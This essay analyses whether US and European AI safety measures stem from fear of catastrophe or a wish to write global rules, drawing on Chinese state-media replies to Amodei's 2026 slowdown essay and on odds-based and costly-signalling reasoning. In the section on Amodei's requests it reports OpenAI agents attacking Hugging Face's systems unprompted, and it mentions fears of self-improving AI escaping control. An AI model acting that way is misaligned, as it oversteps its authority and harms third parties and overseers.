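# Is Western AI safety policy about catastrophic risk or about writing the rules? How the evidence can tell

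## What are the two motives, and why is it hard to tell them apart?

Over the past few years, governments and companies in the United States and Europe have taken many steps in the name of AI safety. Governments have founded institutes to test powerful AI models and passed laws on the developers of such models, and companies have published limits on their own work. The US government has also restricted the advanced chips that Chinese firms can buy. The people behind these steps usually cite the risk of mass harm, either because someone misuses advanced AI or because its makers lose control of it. Chinese officials and state newspapers often suspect that talk of catastrophe helps the United States hold China back and keep writing the rules that other countries must follow.

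The answer matters because if Chinese officials think a warning is a tactic, they will discount it and any agreement based on it. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, adds that amid rivalry, a government may mistake another country's technical malfunction for an attack. The US and China are now setting up a dialogue on AI, which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026).

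### The terms of the argument

Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm. One route to it is misuse. In 2024 four US senators, including Mitt Romney, warned that AI could one day help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The other route is loss of control. Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper about AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities. Gao and his co-authors expected catastrophe unless people took countermeasures (Sheehan, 2024, *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*).

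Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected warnings of this sort from the US and China. They searched for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection shows that the fear exists in both countries but not how common it is. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, thinks the fear is much less common in China, where policymakers worry more about deepfakes of leaders, children's safety and social unrest.

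A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* counts Fable 5.1, from the US company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as frontier models. Laws usually set the boundary by how much computation a developer uses to train the model, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations).

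The rule-setting motive is the aim of deciding which AI rules apply globally, to keep an advantage over rivals. A possible example comes from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, which wrote in its 2024 strategic vision that AI safety practices "must be globally adopted to the greatest extent possible". Anyone who thinks a dangerous model threatens people everywhere will find that natural, but a Chinese official might notice that an American agency wanted to help decide what the practices were. The official might also notice that China, as Wasil and Durgin point out, was not in the network of national institutes that the United States was then forming.

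The containment reading is the Chinese interpretation that Western AI safety policy serves mainly to restrain China. In September 2026, the state-run newspaper Global Times described an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as "packed with containment provisions", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A person can accept this reading and still believe that the danger from AI is real. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

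A domestic restraint is a measure by which a country limits its own AI firms or a company limits itself. Chan reports that developers in China, for example, must register most new public-facing models with the government and that the models must pass a series of tests before release. A rival-only measure limits foreign competitors but not the adopter's own AI development. The standard example is the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which reduce American chipmakers' sales but let American laboratories keep buying the same chips. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent confirmed in November 2026 that the restrictions would continue.

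### Discourse power

Chinese officials had words for suspicions about rule-writing long before anyone argued about frontier models. The central term is *huayuquan*, which translators usually render as "discourse power". Murphy, in *Huayuquan 话语权*, explains it as both the right to speak and be heard and the power to set the limits of acceptable debate. *Quan* can mean either a right or a power, and DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) cites Chinese state media essays in which writers try to work out which one a speaker means. So a call for more *huayuquan* may be a request to join the discussion or a bid to lead it.

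Chen's *Discourse Power* traces the term's political use to around 2008, when foreign governments and media criticised China over unrest in Tibet. Chinese officials and scholars increasingly blamed such criticism on China's weak voice in world opinion, which Western media dominated. Xi Jinping took up the theme in 2013 and has returned to it often. In technology, the idea became linked to standards. DigiChina records that Wang Xiujun, then a deputy director of China's internet regulator, told a national standards committee in 2016 that "whoever sets standards has discourse power".

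An official with that view will want to know who drafted a safety standard before asking whether it prevents accidents. That official probably wants China to draft some standards too. Xi told the Politburo in 2021 that China needed international discourse power to match its national strength, according to Chen. That ambition may make Chinese officials quick to see the same one in Americans, but they could still be right.

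Still, a disagreement over terms can have a more mundane cause. When the two governments announced their new dialogue in September 2026, the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) attributes the difference to President Trump's dislike of the word AI, a simpler explanation than the American attempt to impose a term that someone looking for discourse power might see.

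### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes a simpler problem, because it means both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on this problem, borrows a distinction in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that something in the surroundings does to the system. A self-driving car that has no fault but whose sensors perform poorly in some conditions has a safety problem. If an attacker breaks into the car's software, that is a security problem, though it may lead to a safety accident.

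Zhao, of Wuhan University, opens with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government created in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and criminal misuse. English speakers noticed at once, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised the concern that the new name reflected a dangerous narrowing of focus. The change disappears in Chinese if the translator uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". Zhao wants engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word for protective security, for the other sense. He admits that laws and national standards have long used *anquan* for both.

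In political writing the word has an even broader meaning. For years, senior Communist Party leaders spoke of making AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan judges from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. A Chinese standards committee's requirements for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, cover several senses of the word. Providers must be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, which a Western reader would call AI safety. They must also guard against text that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, which the same reader would call censorship.

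Competent readers therefore disagree about the same Chinese text. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, took it as a sign of surprising agreement with Western developers about safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project objected that ten of the signatories had also contributed to official standards that list violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks. Colville's evidence is good on what regulators demand, but it doesn't rule out Singer's reading, because a company can worry about both censorship and losing control of a model.

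Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. When the Party leadership called for an oversight system for AI *anquan* in July 2024, it put the clause near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, and that they dealt with online content elsewhere in the document.

Translation can confuse readers in both countries. After Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in English that Xi wanted the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and to keep AI under human control. An American might take "security risks" to mean hackers or spies, though the mention of human control suggests a concern about accidents. When US officials publish documents on AI security, as the Trump administration did in June 2026, a Chinese version can use the same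 word for the fear that a model will misbehave and the fear that China will get ahead.

Translation can't explain the whole dispute, though. Global Times makes its accusation in English, and the English phrase "national security" already covers both bioterrorism and rivalry with China.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

The two motives often lead people to support the same measure. A person who fears catastrophe may want to keep advanced chips from China so that fewer laboratories race toward dangerous systems, while a person who wants American primacy will back the same restriction for the advantage it brings. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes such an alliance between Washington hawks and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good and that has shaped much American thinking about AI risk. When either motive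 would lead someone to vote for the restriction, the vote doesn't show which one they have.

One person can also hold both motives. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei, in his September essay, asked his own industry to slow down, a domestic restraint, and asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, a rival-only measure. Zhang thinks Amodei sincerely believes the reasoning behind the second request, that AI may multiply national power and so democracies should lead in it. When she explained this to a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI, he found it almost too simple to be true. She writes that political analysts in Beijing study American balance sheets and polls and look for a coordinated plot, so they often miss both the conviction and the infighting. Her evidence is partly anecdotal, but the difficulty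 she describes is real. Asking which motive is the true one may be pointless when someone holds both, and it's more useful to ask what he would do if they conflicted, for example if slowing down meant losing the lead to China.

Companies' financial interests make the two motives even harder to tell apart. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) concludes that the American companies want to keep their market dominance, and cites their continued spending on computing power, their new models and their preparations to go public. If that is correct, it would count against the companies' sincerity, but it wouldn't establish that they set out to contain China, because a firm protecting its market has reason to hinder American competitors too.

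American politicians say openly that they want to beat China at AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Bessent did so in September 2026, in the same remarks in which he said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they build. But officials rarely say that a particular safety rule exists for that purpose, because the admission would give other countries a reason to reject the rule. Their silence therefore doesn't show whether they have that motive.

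Western observers face the same puzzle about China. In 2023 the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by 29 parties on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan could not tell at the time whether the signature showed "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". Chinese officials had reason to sign whether or not they feared those risks, because the declaration put no new requirements on its signatories and they had often worried that others would shut them out of international rule-making.

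### Motive, purpose and effect

People arguing about Western AI policy often confuse a person's motive, a measure's purpose and its effect. The motive is why someone supports the measure. The purpose is what its drafters designed it to do, which readers can usually infer from its text, its scope and the reasons the drafters gave. The effect is whatever results from the measure, including things nobody wanted.

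The chip restrictions show how far a policy's motives, purpose and effects can diverge. One official may support the restrictions out of fear that a Chinese laboratory will lose control of a model, while another may want American companies to win. The rule they write has the same purpose in either case, to keep certain chips from Chinese buyers. Chan reports that Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, think runaway self-improvement is still far off. The restrictions presumably contribute to that shortage, so they may be weakening in China a fear that some of their supporters want Chinese leaders to share. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily, another state newspaper, says the American efforts have failed and points to the success of cheaper Chinese models.

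None of this shows what the supporters wanted. A restriction that hurts Chinese firms may come from people who were thinking only about bioweapons, so the damage doesn't prove hostility. Nor can we infer a law's effects from its supporters' sincerity, because a frightened legislator can write a law that protects nobody and unintentionally entrenches the largest American firms. Searching for a single motive behind legislation is often hopeless, because hundreds of people vote on it for different reasons.

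Effects and purposes can still be evidence about motives if someone supplies the step that connects them. If drafters could foresee that a rule would miss the danger they named and burden only a rival, and they kept it unchanged after critics pointed this out, it is reasonable to suspect they had another aim. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, looks for mismatches of roughly this sort. He sees the US government asking to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, and he faults the Chinese government for calling for substantive talks without publishing a clear agenda. Observers don't need to know anyone's private thoughts to check whom a measure binds, how much it burdens the side that adopts it, how easily that side can drop it, whether it reduces the danger, and whether the rival gets the same terms.

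## What does the Chinese containment reading claim, and who holds it?

The dispute over Amodei's essay in September 2026 illustrates what the containment reading claims. Amodei asked American companies to slow down and Washington to hold Chinese companies back, leaving readers to decide how the two requests fit together. State newspapers, officials and scholars in China responded within two days. They agreed that he was wrong about China, but for different reasons, and some accepted that the danger he described was real.

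### What Amodei asked for

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement. AI models had started to help build their successors, and he thought this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models. The second was an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents (models that take actions on their own) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

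He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He did not mean a halt to training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for the others. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the US and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible and with attention to verification. Amodei added that the steps need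 not come strictly in that order. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation.

Amodei made his requests about China alongside this plan. Besides the ban on selling chips and chipmaking tools, Stan lists two loopholes that Amodei wanted Washington to close: smuggling, and the use of foreign data centres, where Chinese firms can rent chips they can't buy. He also backed measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's stronger one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted better protection against model theft. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

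Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led Chinese projects, because if they slowed by more, China would pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons for fearing that outcome. Projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were preventing, meaning the risks that a model acts against its makers' intentions. Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore used both a concern about catastrophe and a concern about power to support the same restrictions.

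Anthropic's CEO wanted to increase the American lead as well as protect it. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", echoing the Biden administration's language.

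Amodei's hopes for an agreement with China were more tentative. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a post on a blog hostile to him, quotes him as hoping that Trump and Xi would agree at their September summit to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. In the longer term he wanted the two countries to put "a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", though he expected military incentives to make that very difficult. The blogger replies that nobody could detect a violation, because developers can work on closed networks, whereas a nuclear test is easy to detect from outside. Amodei's essay also mentions the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which two hostile governments faced a similar problem. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks those talks would have been a better model for the whole essay. He doubts that Chinese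 leaders will negotiate after an American executive has called their country "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

### How people in China replied

Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI*, an editorial published the next day, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and singled out three measures: the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and the tighter security against model theft. It objected to Amodei's remark that democracies "must not be naive" about China. According to the editorial, he proposed to choke off China first and then negotiate a conditional slowdown from a stronger position. It concluded that he wanted to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance, and it compared this with Pax Silica, a US initiative that it also accused of excluding China.

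The editorial is unfair about the order of events. Amodei wrote that his steps could happen out of sequence, and he hoped for an agreement on bioweapons that same month. But he did not offer to lift any chip restriction in return, so the editorial is accurate on that point. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already used the editorial's main phrase in June, so the phrase was not a Chinese invention. The article applied it to an earlier essay in which Amodei described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that used supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies.

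China Daily followed on September 14, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had endorsed Amodei's call. It described the three men's position as a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware quotes the paper as alleging three aims: to blunt China's advance, to win favourable policy in the United States, and to keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. Only the first concerns China. The editorial writers judged the chip curbs a failure and thought Washington was now turning to restrictions on software, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Yet they supported the planned AI-safety dialogue with the US and wanted the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

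The Foreign Ministry was milder than either newspaper. Asked about the essay at a press conference on September 14, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He did not say that the warnings hid another motive.

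Reports conflict about what the Commerce Ministry was responding to. Stan writes that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and mocks the ministry for treating a chief executive's personal post as White House policy. KPBS connects the ministry's complaint about an American "monopoly of the AI industry" to an advisory from the week before the essay, in which the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry replied that the accusation was groundless and that many AI companies use the technique. It may have made both remarks. If it was responding only to the agencies, it had not mistaken a chief executive's views for US policy, because the advisory was an act of the US government.

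Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Amodei wanted further restrictions to protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, because Chinese open-source models were challenging the company on cost, performance and popularity with developers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, thought Amodei contradicted himself by asking for both cooperation with China and measures to slow it down. All these interviews come from a state newspaper that chose whom to quote, so we can learn from them what an approved critic could say, but not what most Chinese scholars think.

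*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xin Qiang of Fudan University thinks American policymakers worry so much about China catching up that they may push safety and long-term risks aside. This is nearly the opposite of the charge that they use safety to contain China, although Xin also warned that governance should not become "a tool to lock in existing technological advantages".

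Amodei drew opposite suspicions from Washington and Beijing. On September 14, Trump called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS. Global Times had read the same essay as a plan to keep China behind.

### Four claims that evidence can check

Across their replies, the critics made four claims: that American executives exaggerate the danger, that the remedies they propose burden China, that American companies profit from those remedies, and that China gets no part in writing the rules. Each claim could be true without the others, and hardly any of the critics made all four.

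Whether executives exaggerate the danger of AI is a separate question from whether they exaggerate the danger of a Chinese lead. Xiang called the second danger "groundless". Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, was sceptical about the first. He told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is, though he also wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously. But the Global Times editorial itself lists "technological runaway" among the challenges that face all humanity. And Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an essay of September 13 that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacks. He had the models of Anthropic and OpenAI in mind. If he thought the two companies were making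 up their models' abilities, he would have had less reason to warn that those abilities threatened China's critical infrastructure.

A Chinese government document is even stronger evidence against the idea that American executives invented the danger. On September 14, the Standardisation Administration of China released an updated AI safety governance framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The Straits Times reports that the drafters saw a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" in AI, the process that Amodei had put first among his reasons. They wrote that people should be vigilant about whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed what humans can anticipate and control. The drafters are unlikely to have added this in the two days after Amodei's essay, and they had no reason to support American companies' share prices. The executives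 could still be exaggerating how soon the danger will arrive. Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months falls between March and September 2027, when independent evaluators could check whether a swarm of agents has the abilities he predicted. A year without such an attack would prove less, because he said only that a swarm could be capable of one.

The claim that the remedies fall on China is true of about half of what Amodei asked for. The chip ban and the measures against distillation would limit Chinese developers, but the outside evaluators would work inside American companies, and the agreed limits would slow those companies down. The Chinese critics could have emphasized more that Amodei wanted American companies to slow down only as far as their lead allows, but set no limit on the lead itself. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that an obvious question in Beijing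 is what cooperation would consist of when Washington wants help with frontier safety but restricts China's access to the most advanced computing. Amodei answers that a larger lead gives American companies more room to slow down, so the two requests need not contradict each other, although Xiang thought they did.

Global Times also said that Amodei had a "hidden agenda". This is the weakest part of its case, because he announced that he wanted to slow China's progress. He had already explained why in July, in a statement on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes his view that China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips, and that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier. He said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would use superior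 models to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. "Containment" is a fair word for what Amodei wants, but people still dispute whether containing China makes a catastrophe less likely.

Bauschard, an American who writes about AI and education, doubts that Amodei has shown this. He agrees that the US can't stop while China continues, but he finds the argument about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country that leads on a model benchmark still needs minerals, factories, energy and engineers to build drones. He also notices that Amodei expects AI to become hard for anyone to control, but in the passages on China describes it as obeying whichever government owns it. And he warns that a very large American lead might make Chinese leaders think they are running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict it was supposed to deter.

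There is some public evidence on whether American companies gain commercially. People's Daily Online cites an Associated Press report that the stock market debuts Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Liu Shaoshan, talk of danger might help because once people believe that AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology firm, which raises barriers to entry and lifts its valuation. Some Americans agree, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic.

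Amodei had rejected that accusation in July. He said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His denial doesn't settle much, since restrictions on Chinese competitors would help Anthropic whatever he intended. But the July episode weakens China Daily's portrayal of three companies acting together, because SpaceX and later OpenAI joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in a public statement supporting open-weight models, and Anthropic did not. Less than two months later Altman and Musk backed Amodei's slowdown, so they may have coordinated on that, but the three companies were hardly a settled bloc. A fair test of the commercial claim would compare what Anthropic stands to earn from the restrictions with what it would lose by slowing down.

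The charge that China is shut out of rule-making best fits Amodei's second step. Companies in democratic countries would agree on standards among themselves, and China could join only a later conversation between governments. China Daily compared the arrangement to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The comparison is reasonable, since China might have to accept standards it had no part in writing.

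The charge doesn't fit the third step, in which Amodei wanted governments to seek an agreement with China. China also had other places to argue for its own rules. Global Times itself reported that in July 2026 China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, promoted the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative at the first UN dialogue on AI governance. And when Amodei published his essay, Chinese and American officials were already planning to discuss the safety of frontier AI that month, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A further test of the claim is whether Chinese experts help to draft the standards or only receive the finished text.

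### Opinion beyond the state newspapers

Four months before the dispute, Calvin Duff reported in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) that Western warnings about AI were getting a surprisingly friendly reception in China. During a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI, Duff had collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays.

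All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years, and none takes a favourable view of China. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for an American AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in "Superintelligence Strategy" that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the US and China. In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

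Duff found that 85% of the sources, about 52, took no position on what the essays said. If the containment reading had been the usual response, we would expect many more of the writers to have objected. State-affiliated outlets gave the essays little coverage. The Paper, a state news site, covered two, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Duff concludes that there was no coherent state-led account of transformative AI in China at the time.

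But many of these readers never saw the passages most likely to offend them. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the US and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The figure was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial site, translated nearly all of Amodei's text but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Duff thinks editors most likely censored themselves, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some writers did discuss the China passages. The editors may also have guessed their audience cared more about technology than geopolitics.

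These omissions limit what we can conclude from the 85%. A writer who summarises an essay without its attack on the Chinese government hasn't said what he thinks of the attack. Taking no position isn't endorsement either, so Duff's description of the coverage as "sympathetic" goes further than the neutral label supports. The sample also leans towards technology and finance media and covers only four essays. It is good evidence that Chinese technologists had taken in the warnings about AI by May 2026, but poor evidence of how they would react to the demands that went with them.

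Some Chinese scholars have also worked with Western politicians on AI risk. In April, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, two leading Chinese academics, joined a panel on existential risk from AI hosted by US senator Bernie Sanders. A widely shared Chinese commentary on the event stressed Sanders's fears about existential risk and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. At least in this case, a Western warning paired with a treaty proposal got a respectful hearing.

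The mood among technologists had soured by September. Zhang describes a widely shared Chinese-language blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published on September 13. Liu expected AI to match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes models run fast, and he didn't think American companies were overselling the technology. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He wrote that Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

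Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu Shengyu in the comments and on Chinese sites where technologists gather, and sympathetic coverage in outlets including the state-owned Yicai. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang concludes that the Chinese group with the closest contact with American AI researchers is starting to see nothing but anti-Chinese ideology in them. Online comments overrepresent angry people, so the shift may be smaller than it looks. Liu's objection also differs from the one in Global Times. Lifting every restriction on China would not satisfy him if Anthropic still controlled the most advanced AI, because he wants everyone to have it cheaply and openly.

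## What kind of evidence can separate the two motives?

An observation favours one motive over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that motive. For example, a law that makes a country's own AI companies test their models for danger is probably a sign of real concern, but how strong a sign depends on how likely a legislature that only wanted to write the rules would be to pass the same law.

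To separate the two motives, we need evidence that one would often produce and the other seldom would. Speeches about catastrophe mostly fail this standard, because an executive who fears AI will warn the public, and so will one who hopes to scare legislators into hampering his competitors. Hostile remarks about China don't help much either, since a person can dislike the Chinese government and also fear AI.

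### The arithmetic of evidence

The principle is easiest to apply with odds. Odds of 1 mean that two explanations are equally probable, and odds of 2 mean that the first is twice as probable as the second. When we learn a new fact, we multiply the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact if the first explanation is true divided by its probability if the second is true:

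new odds = old odds × P(fact, if concern) ÷ P(fact, if rule-setting)

The numbers in this example are invented. A hypothetical government either fears catastrophe or wants to set the rules, and an observer starts by giving the two motives even odds. The government passes a safety law that binds its own companies, then restricts chip sales to a rival.

| Observation (invented numbers) | Probability if concern | Probability if rule-setting | Likelihood ratio | Odds of concern afterwards |
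|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 |
| Domestic safety law | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chip control on a rival | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.1 |

The law doubles the odds of concern, which raises its probability from 50% to 67%. The chip control then multiplies the odds by 0.56, which lowers the probability to 53%. An observer who knew only about the law would reach 67%, and one who knew only about the chip control would reach 36%, though both would have reasoned correctly from true facts. An American senator and a Chinese editorial writer may likewise disagree because they are working from different facts.

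The absence of a law is evidence too. If a concerned government passes a law with probability 0.6, it fails to pass one with probability 0.4, while a rule-setting government fails to with probability 0.7. Had no law appeared, the observer would have multiplied the odds of concern over rule-setting by 0.57. So someone who holds the containment reading can't count both the passing of a domestic law and the failure to pass one as support. If he thinks a rule-setting government is more likely than a concerned one to pass a law, as camouflage, he has to count the absence of a law as some evidence of concern.

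The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. An official in Beijing who began with a 20% chance that the government was sincere (odds of 1 to 4) would move only to 22% after seeing both measures. Reaching odds of 4 to 1 in favour of sincerity would take four independent facts, each as strong as the invented law, and no evidence against sincerity.

Multiplying the two ratios makes sense only if the same actor took both steps. In the United States, a state legislature can pass a safety law while a federal department restricts chips. The observer should then keep the odds separate, at 2 for the legislature and 0.56 for the department. Combining them into 1.1 would suggest that the country has no clear motive, even though the legislature might be worried about the risk and the department might want to win.

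Even with one actor, we can multiply the original ratios only if, under each motive, the first step doesn't change the chance of the second. A rule-setting government that planned to restrict chips might pass a weak domestic law to look fair. Suppose the plan raises its chance of passing one from 0.3 to 0.5. The law's ratio then drops from 2 to 1.2, and the odds after both measures are 0.67 instead of 1.1. Critics who say a domestic law is just for show are in effect arguing that this chance is higher, and they could support that by showing, for example, that the drafters left out any means of enforcement.

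The example also leaves out a third hypothesis, that the government has both motives. Such a government has the worried government's reason to pass the law, so we might put the probability of its doing so at 0.6. It also has the ambitious government's reason to restrict chips, so we might put that probability at 0.9. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, then once we observe both measures, concern alone has a probability of 27%, rule-setting alone 24%, and both together 49%. The two measures barely distinguish concern alone from rule-setting alone, but they favour the mixture. Perhaps 0.6 is too high, because a government that also wants to lead may hesitate to slow its own companies. With 0.45 instead, the mixture would still be the most likely, at 42%.

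To learn which aim comes first for people who have both, we need cases in which the aims conflict and someone has to pay.

### Signals that cost something

Scholars of international relations studied a similar problem long before anyone regulated AI. A government has reason to promise to defend an ally even if it is bluffing, so the promise alone shows little. It becomes informative when it carries a burden that a bluffer probably wouldn't accept. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can take on such a burden. They can tie their hands, by committing themselves in front of a domestic audience that will punish them if they back out, or sink costs, by spending money at the outset on measures such as mobilising troops.

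In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) distinguishes sunk costs from tied-hands costs by when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the leader does later. A leader bears a sunk cost now and cannot recover it. He bears a tied-hands cost later, and only if he breaks his word. The other two combinations are installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall later, whether or not anyone tests the promise, like the expense of running a nuclear base in an ally's country once it is built. Reducible costs fall now, but the leader can recover them by keeping the promise, as a tenant gets back a deposit.

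Quek then ran experiments to see which signals people believe. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, people found a signal more credible than a free one only when its cost was high. With reducible costs, even a low cost made a signal more credible. The experiments measured what people believe, which isn't always what they ought to believe. But they suggest that Chinese officials may ignore small American gestures that an American might expect to each earn a little credit.

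*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four mechanisms to AI. A company or government ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing models. The paper's examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities. Its examples of installment costs include long-term verification and tools that track how data centres use their chips. Investment in models whose workings people can follow more easily is a reducible cost.

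Some of these examples are better signals than others. A company that builds a testing facility pays for it, but when a government requires licences, companies pay most of the bill and the government's own losses are mainly political. A public commitment constrains whoever makes it only if somebody will notice a breach and punish it. CSET warns that companies may think about these losses differently from governments, and that officials who lack context may misread a signal.

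The sacrifice must also be one that an insincere actor would be less willing to make. Chip restrictions reduce American chipmakers' sales, but a government that cared only about staying ahead would accept that loss to keep its lead. Giving up the lead would be stronger evidence. If a company held back its best model for safety testing while a competitor caught up, it would be hard to explain that decision by a wish to win.

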